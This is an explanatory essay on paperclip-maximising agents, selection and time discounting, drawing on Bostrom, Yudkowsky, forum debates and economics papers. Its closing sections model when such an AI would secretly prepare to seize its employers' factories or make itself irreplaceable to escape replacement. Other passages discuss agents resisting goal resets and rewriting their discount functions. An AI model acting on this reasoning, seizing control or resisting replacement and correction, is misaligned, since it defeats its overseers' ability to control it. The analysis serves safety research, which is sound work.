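# Single-objective optimisers: whether they could survive selection, and how time discounting changes what they do

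## The single-goal agent and the question of whether it could last

A single-objective optimiser, or single-goal agent, is an agent that makes every choice to serve one final goal and values everything else only as a means to it. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that values only the number of paperclips in the world. Philosophers and AI researchers have used it since 2003, mostly to argue about what a very intelligent machine might want. The example also raises questions in evolutionary biology and economics about whether such an agent could arise and, if it did, whether it could compete with rivals that put their resources into growth. Much of the answer depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares little about the distant future will start making paperclips early, using up metal that it could have used for something else.

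### The paperclip maximiser

In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a paperclip maximiser as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its score for a whole history of the universe is the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, so a thousand clips that last ten years are worth the same to it as two thousand that last five. The agent needn't know everything and may overlook the best plan, but it counts as a paperclip maximiser because, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. A second of paperclip existence counts equally whether it falls tomorrow or in a billion years. This means the agent doesn't discount the future at all, and one that did would need a different scoring rule.

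The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper lists ways in which a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) would differ from earlier inventions. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no urge to free itself, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. Later, the paper presents the paperclip example as an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in the goal system and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

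It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips in a message of 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, and Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it, so the dates are weak evidence of who had the idea first. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits Yudkowsky, but an earlier version credited conversations between the two men.

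The intended lesson is also in dispute, and this matters more because the two readings give different accounts of how a single-goal agent might arise. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips were a suitable example because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because they carry no emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many readers took the story to be about a badly chosen instruction, in which the makers ask for paperclips and get them. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the makers give the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. This is why the machine is now also called a squiggle maximiser, after tiny molecular shapes that nobody asked for. AI researchers call the bad instruction an outer alignment failure and the unintended goal that emerges in training an inner alignment failure. The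 first reading requires somebody to specify a foolish goal, while the second requires only that training fail to produce the intended one, even if nobody wants paperclips or anything like them.

### Tyler's challenge

Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, doubted that the example of a paperclip maximiser was very relevant to the real world. In a LessWrong discussion of the complexity of value, the thesis that what humans care about doesn't reduce to one or a few simple rules, he accepted that paperclip maximisers are possible in theory. But he asked who would build one, why, and how long it would last in the wild.

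Others in the discussion replied that paperclips were a metaphor for any very powerful system whose aims humans would find worthless, and that a mindless, cockroach-like superintelligence filling the universe with its DNA would also count. Tyler objected to grouping the two together because the cockroach spreads its own heritable information, whereas the paperclip maximiser uses resources to make objects that are not copies of itself. He called such machines "handicapped" for this reason. A sceptic could picture only a paperclip manufacturer whose IT department somehow outperformed every other contender without the government intervening. Another participant didn't find this contrived, arguing that plenty of businesses already do terrible harm to outsiders, and that a wood chipper that could pick things up but couldn't tell a tree from a person would be both useful and very dangerous.

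Tyler's remark combines questions that need separate answers. The question of origin is who would build the machine and why, and whether design, training or natural selection would ever produce an agent with one final goal. The question of persistence is how long it would last. Both require an account of the agent's behaviour, since what it does with its resources decides whether anyone would want it around and whether its rivals overtake it. But answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a machine could arise once by mistake and vanish within the year, or it could be capable of surviving although no process ever produces it.

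Bostrom and Tyler also have different surroundings in mind. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to stop it. Such an agent is a singleton, a single agent or order so powerful that no rival can challenge it. Selection among rivals cannot remove a paperclip maximiser in that position, so one accident at the start is enough to leave one in power. Tyler, by contrast, assumes a population of competitors when he writes "in the wild". A paperclip maximiser that would lose every long contest with more growth-minded rivals could therefore still be a danger, provided that it becomes a singleton before the contest begins.

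A single-goal agent might survive but lose its goal. Bostrom argues that it would keep the goal. An agent with top goal X judges every option by what it does for X, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, so it has no reason to make the change. He limits the argument to minds with a definite, explicit goal structure, and grants that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal. The argument also covers only deliberate change. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, imagines rogue machines developing inside or around a paperclip-making system and becoming just elusive enough to survive its defences, much as some viruses may have begun as pieces of cellular genetic material that escaped and gained the ability to replicate on their own. This is speculation and rests on one hypothesis about the origin of viruses, but it suggests that a singleton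 without outside rivals may still face selection among its own parts, which Bostrom's argument does not address.

### Goals, selection and fitness

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When results are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another has a one-in-five chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields none. If all the clips last equally long, the second plan has an expected value of 200, so a paperclip maximiser chooses it.

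Paperclips are this agent's final goal, meaning that it wants them for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, such as steel, energy or its own survival. LessWrong describes a machine that improves its own intelligence only because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. An agent with a single final goal can therefore have many different instrumental ones, and someone who watched it mine, trade, negotiate and do research might not guess for a long time that it was doing all of this for paperclips.

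Selection is any process in which some variants multiply, or stay in use, more than others because of their traits. Genes that leave more surviving copies become more common. Selection can also act on investors without anyone reproducing, since those who reinvest and earn more gain a larger share of the market and more influence on prices. Designs undergo selection when firms imitate the products that sell and drop the rest. Selection is particularly fast for software because, as Bostrom points out, an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing once the hardware is there.

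In all these settings, fitness is the long-run rate at which a type increases relative to its rivals. Small differences in growth compound over time. If two types start out equal and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent, the slower type makes up less than 1 per cent of the total after 500 years, even though it has grown the whole time.

An agent's utility and its fitness need not rise together. *Ethics is not geometry*, a LessWrong essay on why human values are hard to pin down, separates the "evolutionary" preference, the result for which a taste evolved, from the "organismal" preference, what the creature itself enjoys. In its examples, humans evolved to like sex because it led to children, yet they use birth control without thinking they have made a mistake. They also like fat, sugar and salt, which once went with good nutrition and now often don't. The gap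 is as wide as it can be in a paperclip maximiser, since a finished paperclip adds nothing to the fitness of the machine that made it. But selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. A paperclip maximiser that spends its first thousand years on growth and defence, because that will mean more paperclips in the end, would fare the same under selection as an agent that did the same things because it valued growth and defence for themselves. Whether it would spend those years that way depends on how it values a paperclip made a thousand years from now.

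### Discounting

An agent discounts when it gives a result less weight the longer the delay before it arrives. In the standard form, exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time:

weight = e^(−rt)

Here t is the delay, r is the discount rate per unit of time, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The agent multiplies the utility of each future result by its weight and adds the products. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the weight halves in about 69 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.01), and after 500 years about 0.7 per cent of it remains.

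| Discount rate per year | Time for the weight to halve | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.7% | about 1 part in 72 billion |

Economists who count in whole years often use the discount factor instead of the discount rate. The discount factor is the share of its weight that a result keeps for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it is about 0.99.

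For a paperclip maximiser that does not discount the future, the value of a single clip that lasts for ever grows without limit. If the agent discounts at 1 per cent a year, the clip's total value is equal to that of 100 undiscounted years, and the first 500 years supply more than 99 of those 100. The discounting agent still values only paperclips, but for practical purposes it disregards almost all the paperclips that could ever exist.

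The philosophy paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* reviews why the exponential form has a special standing. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity and disclaimed any ethical meaning for it. Then in 1955 Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting ensures that a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will carry it out. Not discounting is the special case in which r is zero.

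Hyperbolic discounting uses a discount rate that is high for short delays and falls as the delay grows, as in the rule weight = 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in years. An agent with this rule prefers 150 paperclips in eleven years to 100 in ten, because 150/12 is more than 100/11. Ten years later, it must choose between 100 paperclips immediately and 150 in a year. The 150 are now worth 75 to it, so it takes the 100, reversing its earlier preference although it has learned nothing new.

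People show something like this pattern. Many take $100 now over $120 in a week, but say they would wait the extra week if both sums were a year away. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* warns that these answers, given at a single sitting, do not by themselves show that preferences reverse over time. A person who says she would wait, and a year later does wait, has not reversed her preference. To predict a reversal, one must also assume that her preferences depend only on the delay and not on the date, and when experimenters tested that assumption, a substantial number of subjects did not satisfy it. For an imagined machine one can stipulate the assumption, and then Strotz's result applies in full.

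Pure time preference, or impatience, means valuing a result less only because it is later. Instrumental discounting means giving a later result less weight because it may not arrive, or because the agent can't predict or influence it. Ramsey, who worked out much of the early theory, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", and John Rawls thought that a difference in time alone gives no rational ground for caring less. Neither objection rules out instrumental discounting, and Rawls expressly allowed that a near advantage may count for more when it is more certain.

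Pure time preference and the risk of losing a reward can produce identical behaviour. If the chance per year that the agent or its reward is lost (the hazard rate, h) is constant, the chance that a reward due after t years still arrives is e^(−ht). This is the exponential discounting formula with h as the discount rate. A paperclip maximiser with no pure time preference and a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year will therefore weigh rewards subject to that hazard the same way as one that faces no hazard but has a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year. If an agent has both, the rates add up to 2 per cent, and the weight it gives a reward halves about every 35 years.

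Discounting for risk and pure time preference lead to different behaviour once the agent can reduce the danger it faces. Defences, spare copies and distant outposts all lower the hazard rate, so an agent that discounts only for risk has a reason to make itself safer, and it acts more patiently as it succeeds. A pure time preference doesn't change as the agent becomes safer. Whether the two are equivalent also depends on what is at risk. Paperclips already in a vault may outlast the machine that made them, but its plans for the next millennium won't, so a threat to the machine alone is a reason to turn some steel into paperclips early. Knowing that an agent "discounts the future" is therefore not enough to predict how it would fare in competition.

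### What could answer the question

Tyler wanted somebody to show him a paperclip maximiser, but observation is only one kind of evidence on the question. Mathematical theory can show which discount rates let agents keep their share and which make them dwindle, given a growth rate, a hazard and a way of passing on resources. Even a proven theorem can leave open whether any real population meets its conditions. Experiments can test whether a supposed cause has the supposed effect by changing one thing at a time, though usually on a small scale and over a short time.

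Observing organisms, firms and past populations shows what has survived in the environments that have existed so far, but goals are harder to establish because they have to be inferred from behaviour. *Ethics is not geometry* describes a moth that, on one disputed account, steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon and so ends up circling a lamp. Its flight path is consistent with a belief about the moon, a preference for it or a bare motor programme. Still, if nothing in nature looks like a paperclip maximiser, that is fair evidence that natural selection seldom produces and keeps one, but much weaker evidence about what programmers could produce by mistake.

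## How discounting decides when the agent invests and when it produces

A paperclip maximiser can use steel to make clips or to build factories that will make more clips later. The longer it builds, the more clips it can eventually have, but it has none until it stops building. When it stops depends on its discount rate and on how fast its factories multiply. A forest owner deciding when to fell trees faces the same choice, as does an animal that can use its food to grow or to breed.

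### The waiting rule

Two researchers at the University of Chicago, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive one rule for all such choices: wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. To apply it, suppose the agent can convert all its factories into clips once, at a time it chooses, and that this ends its growth. If it converts after t years it gets R(t) clips, and it gives each of them the weight e^(−rt). The value of the plan today is

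V(t) = R(t) × e^(−rt)

If the agent delays conversion slightly, the number of clips rises at the factories' growth rate, while the weight of each clip falls at the rate r. Delay therefore increases V while the growth rate is above r and reduces it once the growth rate is below r. If the growth rate is falling, the best time to convert is when it reaches r. The same rule applies whether the agent builds its factories or seizes them from others.

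For example, suppose an agent could convert its factories into a million clips today, and the factories grow at 10 per cent a year. In a year they would yield about 1,105,000 clips. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the agent values those at about 1,051,000 present clips, so it waits. At 12 per cent, it values them at about 980,000 and converts the factories today.

Yudkowsky's scoring counts how long each clip lasts as well as how many there are, but this doesn't change when the agent invests and when it produces. An agent with discount rate r values a permanent clip at 1/r clip-years when it is made, whatever the date. This multiplies the value of every plan by the same factor, so the plans keep the same ranking.

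### An agent that never makes a clip

Suppose the factories grow exponentially at a steady rate g, for ever. If the discount rate r is above g, the agent converts them at once. If r is below g, converting later is always better, so the agent waits for ever and never makes a clip. This is the worst possible result by its own standard, although it made no mistake on any single day. If r equals g, all dates are equally good.

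No best plan exists here, however clever the agent is. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) exclude such cases from their theory by assuming that the discounted value still to come shrinks towards zero as time passes. They warn that without this assumption, even a nearly best plan may not exist.

One forum user suggested that exponential discounting would solve this puzzle. Another replied that discounting only changes how fast resources must grow for waiting to be worthwhile. The reply is correct for steady exponential growth. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an agent makes clips if its factories grow at 4 per cent, but never makes any if they grow at 6 per cent.

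A known end date does solve the problem, even for an agent that doesn't discount. If the universe ends in year T, a clip made in year t lasts T − t years. Waiting adds clips at the rate g but shortens how long each one lasts, and the two effects balance when T − t equals 1/g. At 10 per cent growth, the agent therefore builds factories until ten years before the end and then converts everything into clips.

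Slowing growth also leads the agent to convert eventually, provided it discounts at all. If the potential number of clips grows by the same amount every year, its growth rate after t years is 1/t. The agent converts when this rate falls to the discount rate r, which happens after 1/r years, or 20 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent. If the agent spreads through space at constant speed, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t and it converts after 3/r years. That is 60 years at 5 per cent, 300 years at 1 per cent and 3,000 years at 0.1 per cent.

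The cubic case matters because nothing can spread faster than light. Factories may multiply exponentially while there is plenty of material nearby, but eventually the agent can grow only as fast as it reaches new material. The result that an agent never produces therefore depends mostly on assuming that exponential growth can go on for ever. However, an agent with no discount rate, no hazard and no end date still waits for ever under cubic growth, because the growth rate, 3/t, keeps falling but never reaches zero.

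### Growth towards a ceiling

An agent confined to one planet will run short of materials. A common model of this has a stock of factories K that grows at the rate g(1 − K/M), where M is the ceiling. Growth is close to g when the stock is small and close to zero when it is nearly full. Setting the growth rate equal to r gives the size at which the agent converts:

K = M(1 − r/g)

If g is 10 per cent, an agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent converts at 90 per cent of the ceiling, and one with a rate of 5 per cent converts at half of it. An agent with a discount rate of 12 per cent converts at once, because its factories never grow that fast.

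If the agent can convert its factories gradually, it can build up to a certain size, stop, and turn each year's growth into clips for ever. In this model, one more factory adds g(1 − 2K/M) to the yearly growth of the whole stock, because each new factory also uses up room that the others would have grown into. The best stopping point is where this equals r, which gives a stock half as large as in the previous case. In the table, both agents start at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and g is 10 per cent.

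| Discount rate per year | Size at which a one-off converter stops | Years it takes to get there | Stock that a gradual converter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% of M | 92 | 49.5% of M |
| 1% | 90% of M | 68 | 45% of M |
| 5% | 50% of M | 46 | 25% of M |
| 12% | converts at once | 0 | none |

Greater patience can make little difference. A one-off converter with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent waits only 24 years longer than one with a rate of 1 per cent, and gets a tenth more clips. Behaviour changes much more when the discount rate exceeds the maximum growth rate, because the agent then keeps nothing to invest.

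The mathematician Colin Clark proved the corresponding result for renewable resources in 1973. He showed that even an owner with no competitors can make the most money by killing every animal in a stock. People had usually blamed overfishing on competition, since a fisherman who spares a fish only leaves it for somebody else. Extinction is the most profitable outcome for a sole owner when the discount rate is far enough above the stock's maximum growth rate and the last animals can still be caught at a profit. The owner then earns more by selling the animals and investing the money where it grows faster than the stock would. A paperclip maximiser has no outside investment to switch to, but a high discount rate gives it the same reason to use up its factories.

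Ore left in the ground doesn't grow, so if the agent has no use for it in building factories, any discount rate above zero is a reason to turn it into clips immediately. Human mine owners behave differently because of prices. As Tannira and Bettencourt explain, if all the owners sold at once the price would collapse, so in equilibrium they spread out their sales, and the profit on each unit rises at the discount rate. The paperclip maximiser has no such reason to wait, because it values the billionth clip as much as the first.

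This indifference to how many clips it already has also explains why the agent's choice is all-or-nothing. In a simple model where an agent's satisfaction grows only with the logarithm of what it uses, Tannira and Bettencourt find that it uses a fixed share of its stock every period, equal to one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would turn 1 per cent of its stock into clips every year from the first, however fast the stock grew. When satisfaction is instead proportional to the amount used, the agent in the same model either uses everything now or never uses anything. An agent that never produces must therefore be patient and value every additional clip equally.

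Research is also an investment, so the same rule applies. Suppose the maximum output is 100 points a year and the agent has a reliable process that produces 80. An untested process has a 10 per cent chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing, and a year's trial would show which. The trial lowers expected output that year from 80 points to 10, a loss of 70. It also gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of 20 extra points in every later year, or 2 points a year on average. That is a return of just under 3 per cent, so an agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent runs the trial, while one with a rate of 5 per cent never does and could use the worse process for its whole existence.

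### Danger and short foresight

A hazard adds to the discount rate in the waiting rule. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, when a flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. A paperclip maximiser with a pure time preference of 1 per cent and a 4 per cent yearly hazard of losing its factories should wait only while growth exceeds 5 per cent. In the planet example, it would convert at 50 per cent of the ceiling instead of 90 per cent.

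An observer who saw the agent do this couldn't tell whether it was impatient, in danger, or expecting its factories to grow more slowly than the observer does, because only the gap between growth and discounting affects the decision. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) leaves out both impatience and risk. Its agents pick whichever option makes their wealth grow fastest. Suppose one job pays 100 tonnes of steel after one day and another pays 150 after two, and that finishing a job frees the agent to take the next. The short job brings in 100 tonnes a day and the long one 75, so the agent takes the short one. If both jobs finish ten days later, they bring in about 9 and 12.5 tonnes a day, so the agent takes the long one. The agent is maximising the growth rate of its wealth in both cases, though the switch looks like hyperbolic discounting.

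Limited foresight can also look like impatience, though people disagree about whether to call it discounting. In a forum dispute, one participant gave the example of a weak chess program, which examines only the moves close to the current position. It therefore falls for sacrifices, misses its own chances to make them, and plays as though it valued a quick gain over the result of the game. He argued that limited resources cause all kinds of agents to discount in this way, and that they look further ahead when they have more computing power.

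His opponent objected that the aim in chess is to win, and that winning in five moves is no better than winning in fifty. He argued that the question of how much an agent cares about the future comes before the question of how to calculate. If he were short of computing power, he would use a rougher method of calculation rather than ignore the distant future. He proposed a different example, a man who plans to play go in a coffee shop for ever, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each defeat. A week of lessons loses him 50 points and a week's play, but permanently turns 1 per cent of his remaining losses into wins. Without discounting, he should take lessons every week for ever, like the paperclip maximiser that only builds factories. In this case, discounting does change what he should do.

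The two men were partly arguing about a word. We can't infer a chess program's goal from its short-sightedness, but short-sightedness can have the same effect on behaviour as a discount function that drops to zero a few moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter treat fixed-depth search this way. The difference still matters for predicting an agent's future, because better hardware should extend its foresight but won't change a pure time preference.

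The first participant suggested that an observer could find out which kind of discounting an agent has by making its life safer and seeing whether its discounting stayed the same, as a pure time preference would. Another reply pointed out that a fall in discounting wouldn't show that risk was the only cause, since some impatience might remain. The observer would have to work out how much discounting the risk justifies and check whether the agent discounts more than that, which is difficult when the agent's own estimate of the risk is unknown.

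### Plans that reverse

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can do much worse than one that discounts future rewards exponentially. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, rising towards 1 but never reaching it. An agent that looks only two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It keeps waiting for the same reason and never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs seldom have serious trouble of this sort, presumably because few games have rewards that keep rising in this way.

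The agent that waits for ever under exponential growth follows a consistent preference, whereas the two-step agent keeps breaking its own plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids this if and only if the relative weights it gives to any two future dates stay the same as time passes. If in 2030 the agent values a clip in 2050 twice as much as a clip in 2060, it must still do so in 2049.

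Strotz's result about exponential discounting follows from this condition. Suppose the weight an agent gives to a clip depends only on the delay, and let w(n) be the weight of a clip made n years from now. Today, clips made one and two years from now have weights w(1) and w(2). In a year, the same clips will have weights w(0) and w(1). The ratio stays the same only if w(2)/w(1) equals w(1)/w(0), and the same argument applies to every later pair of years. The weight must therefore shrink by the same factor each year, which is exponential discounting.

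The factory example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the factories' potential output grows by a million clips a year from zero, and the agent weighs a clip by 1/(1 + 0.05 × delay in years). In year 10 it could have 10 million clips at once, but 50 million in year 50 are worth about 16.7 million to it, and 200 million in year 200 are worth about 19 million. Waiting longer always increases the value, so it plans to wait as long as possible. If it were still waiting in year 30, though, it would prefer 30 million clips at once to 50 million in year 50, which would then be worth only 25 million. Its preference changes in year 20, when it abandons its plan and converts everything. An exponential discounter with a rate of 5 per cent also converts in year 20, but it planned to do so from the start.

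Humans may have similar trouble. Strotz noticed that people who start saving in January for Christmas often spend the money on a summer holiday. Some prevent this by putting the money into accounts they can't draw on before December.

An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around its future selves by treating them as other players in a game. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward worth 8 to it now or continue in the hope of a plan worth 9. But its next self will weight rewards differently and choose an option worth only 5 to its present self. A naive agent continues and gets 5, while one that predicts the change takes the 8. One problem with this approach is that the game may have several stable solutions. The two-step agent could collect its reward at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one, and either policy would be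 stable once all its selves expected it.

An agent can stay consistent without discounting exponentially if it gives each calendar date a weight, which can be anything, and doesn't change the weights as time passes. Small departures from consistency, such as those caused by a rounding error in an exponential rule, do little harm. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a study of simulated learning agents, favours a consistent function under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. For example, if an agent weighs a clip made in year t by 1/t², its discount rate in year t is 2/t. Such an agent never converts its resources into clips while it is spreading through space, because its resources grow at a rate of 3/t, which is always higher than its discount rate.

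### When the danger is unknown

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that hyperbolic discounting can come from not knowing how dangerous the world is, so it isn't necessarily a flaw in the agent. Suppose an agent thinks its yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Its average estimate is 5.5 per cent, and it discounts the next year at about that rate. But if the hazard is 10 per cent, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years. If it does survive that long, the hazard is almost certainly 1 per cent, and its average estimate falls to about 1.1 per cent. At the start, it should therefore discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future.

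With a wider range of possible hazards, the curve can be exactly hyperbolic. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a reward is still there after t years is 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists fit the same formula to the choices of people and pigeons.

This agent doesn't reverse its plans. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite", because an agent that plans to wait and then survives learns that waiting is safer than it thought, and so becomes more determined to wait. In *Diminishing Impatience*, the economist Halevy (2005) proved more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly is consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, regardless of how the hazard changes with time.

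Suppose two agents each have a potential output that grows by a million clips a year, and both start with the weights 1/(1 + 0.05t), so on the first day they prefer the same rewards. The first agent has a built-in preference that depends on the delay. It plans to wait, but converts in year 20. The second has no time preference and faces an unknown hazard with a mean of 5 per cent. If nothing has gone wrong by year 20, it has halved its estimate of the hazard to 2.5 per cent, and it keeps waiting as planned.

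Sozou's account therefore does not explain the reversals that people and animals do show. Dasgupta and Maskin explain them by uncertainty about when a reward will come. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Blackberries are the better meal but usually ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early. At first the chance of early blackberries makes them worth watching. As the days pass and they stay unripe, that chance shrinks, and the bird switches to the raspberries. The switch is sensible in the bird's usual surroundings and a mistake only where the timing of rewards is unusual, as it may be in a laboratory.

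### Whether the agent would rewrite its discount function

An agent whose plans will reverse has a reason to alter itself. In year 10, the hyperbolic paperclip maximiser wants to keep its factories, but it can foresee that it will convert them in year 20. If it can edit its own code, it will want to make its discount function measure delays from year 10 instead of from the current moment, so that all its later selves use its year-10 weights. Under steady linear growth, the edited agent values every later conversion above every earlier one, so it never converts its factories and makes no clips. Without the edit, it would have converted them in year 20.

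Yudkowsky describes non-exponential discounting as a war between an agent's successive selves. The self of 2008 pays a dollar to secure one outcome, and the self of 2009 pays another dollar to undo it. A critic replied that a sensible agent would foresee the second payment and so wouldn't waste the first dollar. Different selves can also bargain or bind themselves, just as different people can. Foresight makes the waste less likely, but the agent still has a motive to edit its discounting, because one permanent change takes less effort than negotiating with itself every year.

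An exponential discounter has no such motive. If it simply values later clips less, the discount rate is part of its goal. A more patient successor would spend years building factories when the present agent would rather make clips, so Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals applies to the discount rate as well. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post about controlling AI systems, predicted that self-modifying agents would quickly correct any discounting that got in the way of their goals. He noted that with a little education most investors lengthen their time horizons by a factor of 10 to 100. His prediction is plausible where discounting is a rule of thumb for dealing with uncertainty, as it may be for many investors.

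### Time travel and the case against discount rates

Yudkowsky accepts discounting for inflation, lost investment opportunities and the chance of disaster, but regards pure time preference as a form of discrimination. At 5 per cent a year, sparing one person from torture today would justify the torture of 168 people a century from now. He has the same complaint about AI designers who avoid infinite sums by having the machine ignore everything more than a thousand years away, since it would then give no weight to the galaxy exploding in year 1,001.

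Some readers answered that people reveal a discount rate every time they borrow at interest. This is weak evidence of pure time preference, because interest rates also reflect risk and the other uses of the money. Another reply was that the thousand-year cut-off is less dangerous than it sounds. If people in year 999 would hate to live in a galaxy that was about to explode, a machine that cares about them has a reason to prevent the explosion. This reply doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, because paperclips have no preferences about the future. Yudkowsky's argument is about what people ought to value, and a machine could have a discount rate whether or not it ought to.

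He wrote down his case after talking with Carl Shulman, who had raised a stranger objection. The formula that makes a clip tomorrow worth less than a clip today also makes a clip yesterday worth more. At 5 per cent a year, one clip in the year 1600 would be worth over 1.2 billion clips in 2008. A discounting machine would therefore have an enormous incentive to spend all its resources looking for a way to travel back in time, however small the chance of finding one.

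Armstrong gives a version in which the agent starts out behaving normally. Suppose it puts the chance that time travel is possible at 0.1 per cent and discounts at 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, a clip counts for about 0.1 per cent as much as one made at the start. From then on, a one-in-a-thousand chance of going back to the start is worth more to the agent than making clips in the ordinary way for certain. The agent hasn't reversed any plan, because its earlier self would want it to search for a way back.

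One commenter thought that 0.1 per cent was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answered that exponential discounting would eventually make up for almost any small probability. At 10 per cent a year, lowering the chance by a hundred orders of magnitude delays the search by only about 2,300 years. A better objection is that the agent should multiply the prize by how much another year of research raises the chance of success, rather than by the chance that time travel is possible. That increase could be zero even if time travel is possible. Another commenter pointed out that an agent with no discount rate would value time travel too, because resources taken into the past would have longer to grow.

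Armstrong's remedy is to keep resetting the agent's goal so that clips in the past count for little or nothing. The agent would resist this because past clips are worth the most under its current goal. He therefore relies on a design that lets the makers change the agent's goal and compensate it for any resulting loss. He admits the remedy is incomplete. Before the next reset, the agent could build a second machine to research time travel and bring resources back to the present, when clips still have their full weight.

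## How discounting changes risk-taking, conflict and cooperation

Designers cannot rely on impatience alone to make a machine safe. An impatient paperclip maximiser invests less and stops growing sooner than a patient one. If it hardly cares about next year, it has little reason to start a slow, resource-intensive plan, such as a takeover that needs years of preparation. But impatience does not deter it from plans that are quick or need few resources, and it also weakens the agent's reasons for keeping its agreements.

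### Serving or seizing

Suppose a paperclip maximiser works for people who pay it c clips a year. It could instead spend D years preparing to seize their factories, earning nothing in the meantime. With probability p the attempt succeeds and the agent makes C clips a year for ever. Otherwise it gets nothing more. At a discount rate of r, its job is worth c/r today. The attempt is worth pC/r on the day it happens, or (pC/r) × e^(−rD) today. It therefore gambles if pC × e^(−rD) is greater than c, which is the same as

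r < ln(pC/c) / D

where ln is the natural logarithm. Let p be 0.1 and D be ten years. If success would multiply the agent's income by 20, then pC/c is 2 and the threshold is about 7 per cent a year, so a moderately impatient agent keeps its job. If success would multiply its income by a million, the threshold is about 115 per cent. An agent that impatient values a clip next year at less than a third of a clip today.

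The size of the prize and the chance of success affect the threshold only logarithmically. Making success ten times less likely lowers the threshold for the millionfold prize from 115 to 92 per cent, while doubling the preparation time instead halves it to 58 per cent. Anyone relying on an agent's impatience should therefore focus mainly on making it slow to seize power.

In the model so far, the agent makes no clips while it prepares. If it can instead prepare without losing output, it makes c clips a year for the first D years whichever plan it chooses. After that, it makes c clips a year if it doesn't gamble, or an expected pC if it does. The delay reduces the value of both by the same factor, so the discount rate cancels and the agent gambles whenever pC is greater than c. With the twentyfold prize, it would gamble even at a discount rate of 1,000 per cent. An agent could prepare without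 losing output if it can plan while its machines run, or if the job itself gives it the access it needs.

Between these extremes, a small loss of output gives only a little protection. If preparing for the twentyfold prize reduces the agent's output by a tenth, it takes a discount rate of 24 per cent to deter the agent, instead of 7 per cent. If preparing reduces output by a hundredth, it takes 46 per cent.

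### Danger and haste

A yearly hazard raises an agent's discount rate, but it doesn't always make the agent less likely to rebel. Suppose an agent has a pure time preference of 1 per cent and a 9 per cent yearly hazard that its employers will replace it, so it values its job at ten years' output. Five years of unpaid preparation would give it an even chance of making itself irreplaceable, with no increase in yearly output. It values that chance at about 30 years' output, so it takes the gamble. An agent with no hazard and a pure time preference of 10 per cent would value the same attempt at three years' output and stay in its job. Both agents discount their wages at 10 per cent a year, but winning would remove the first agent's hazard and lower its rate to 1 per cent.

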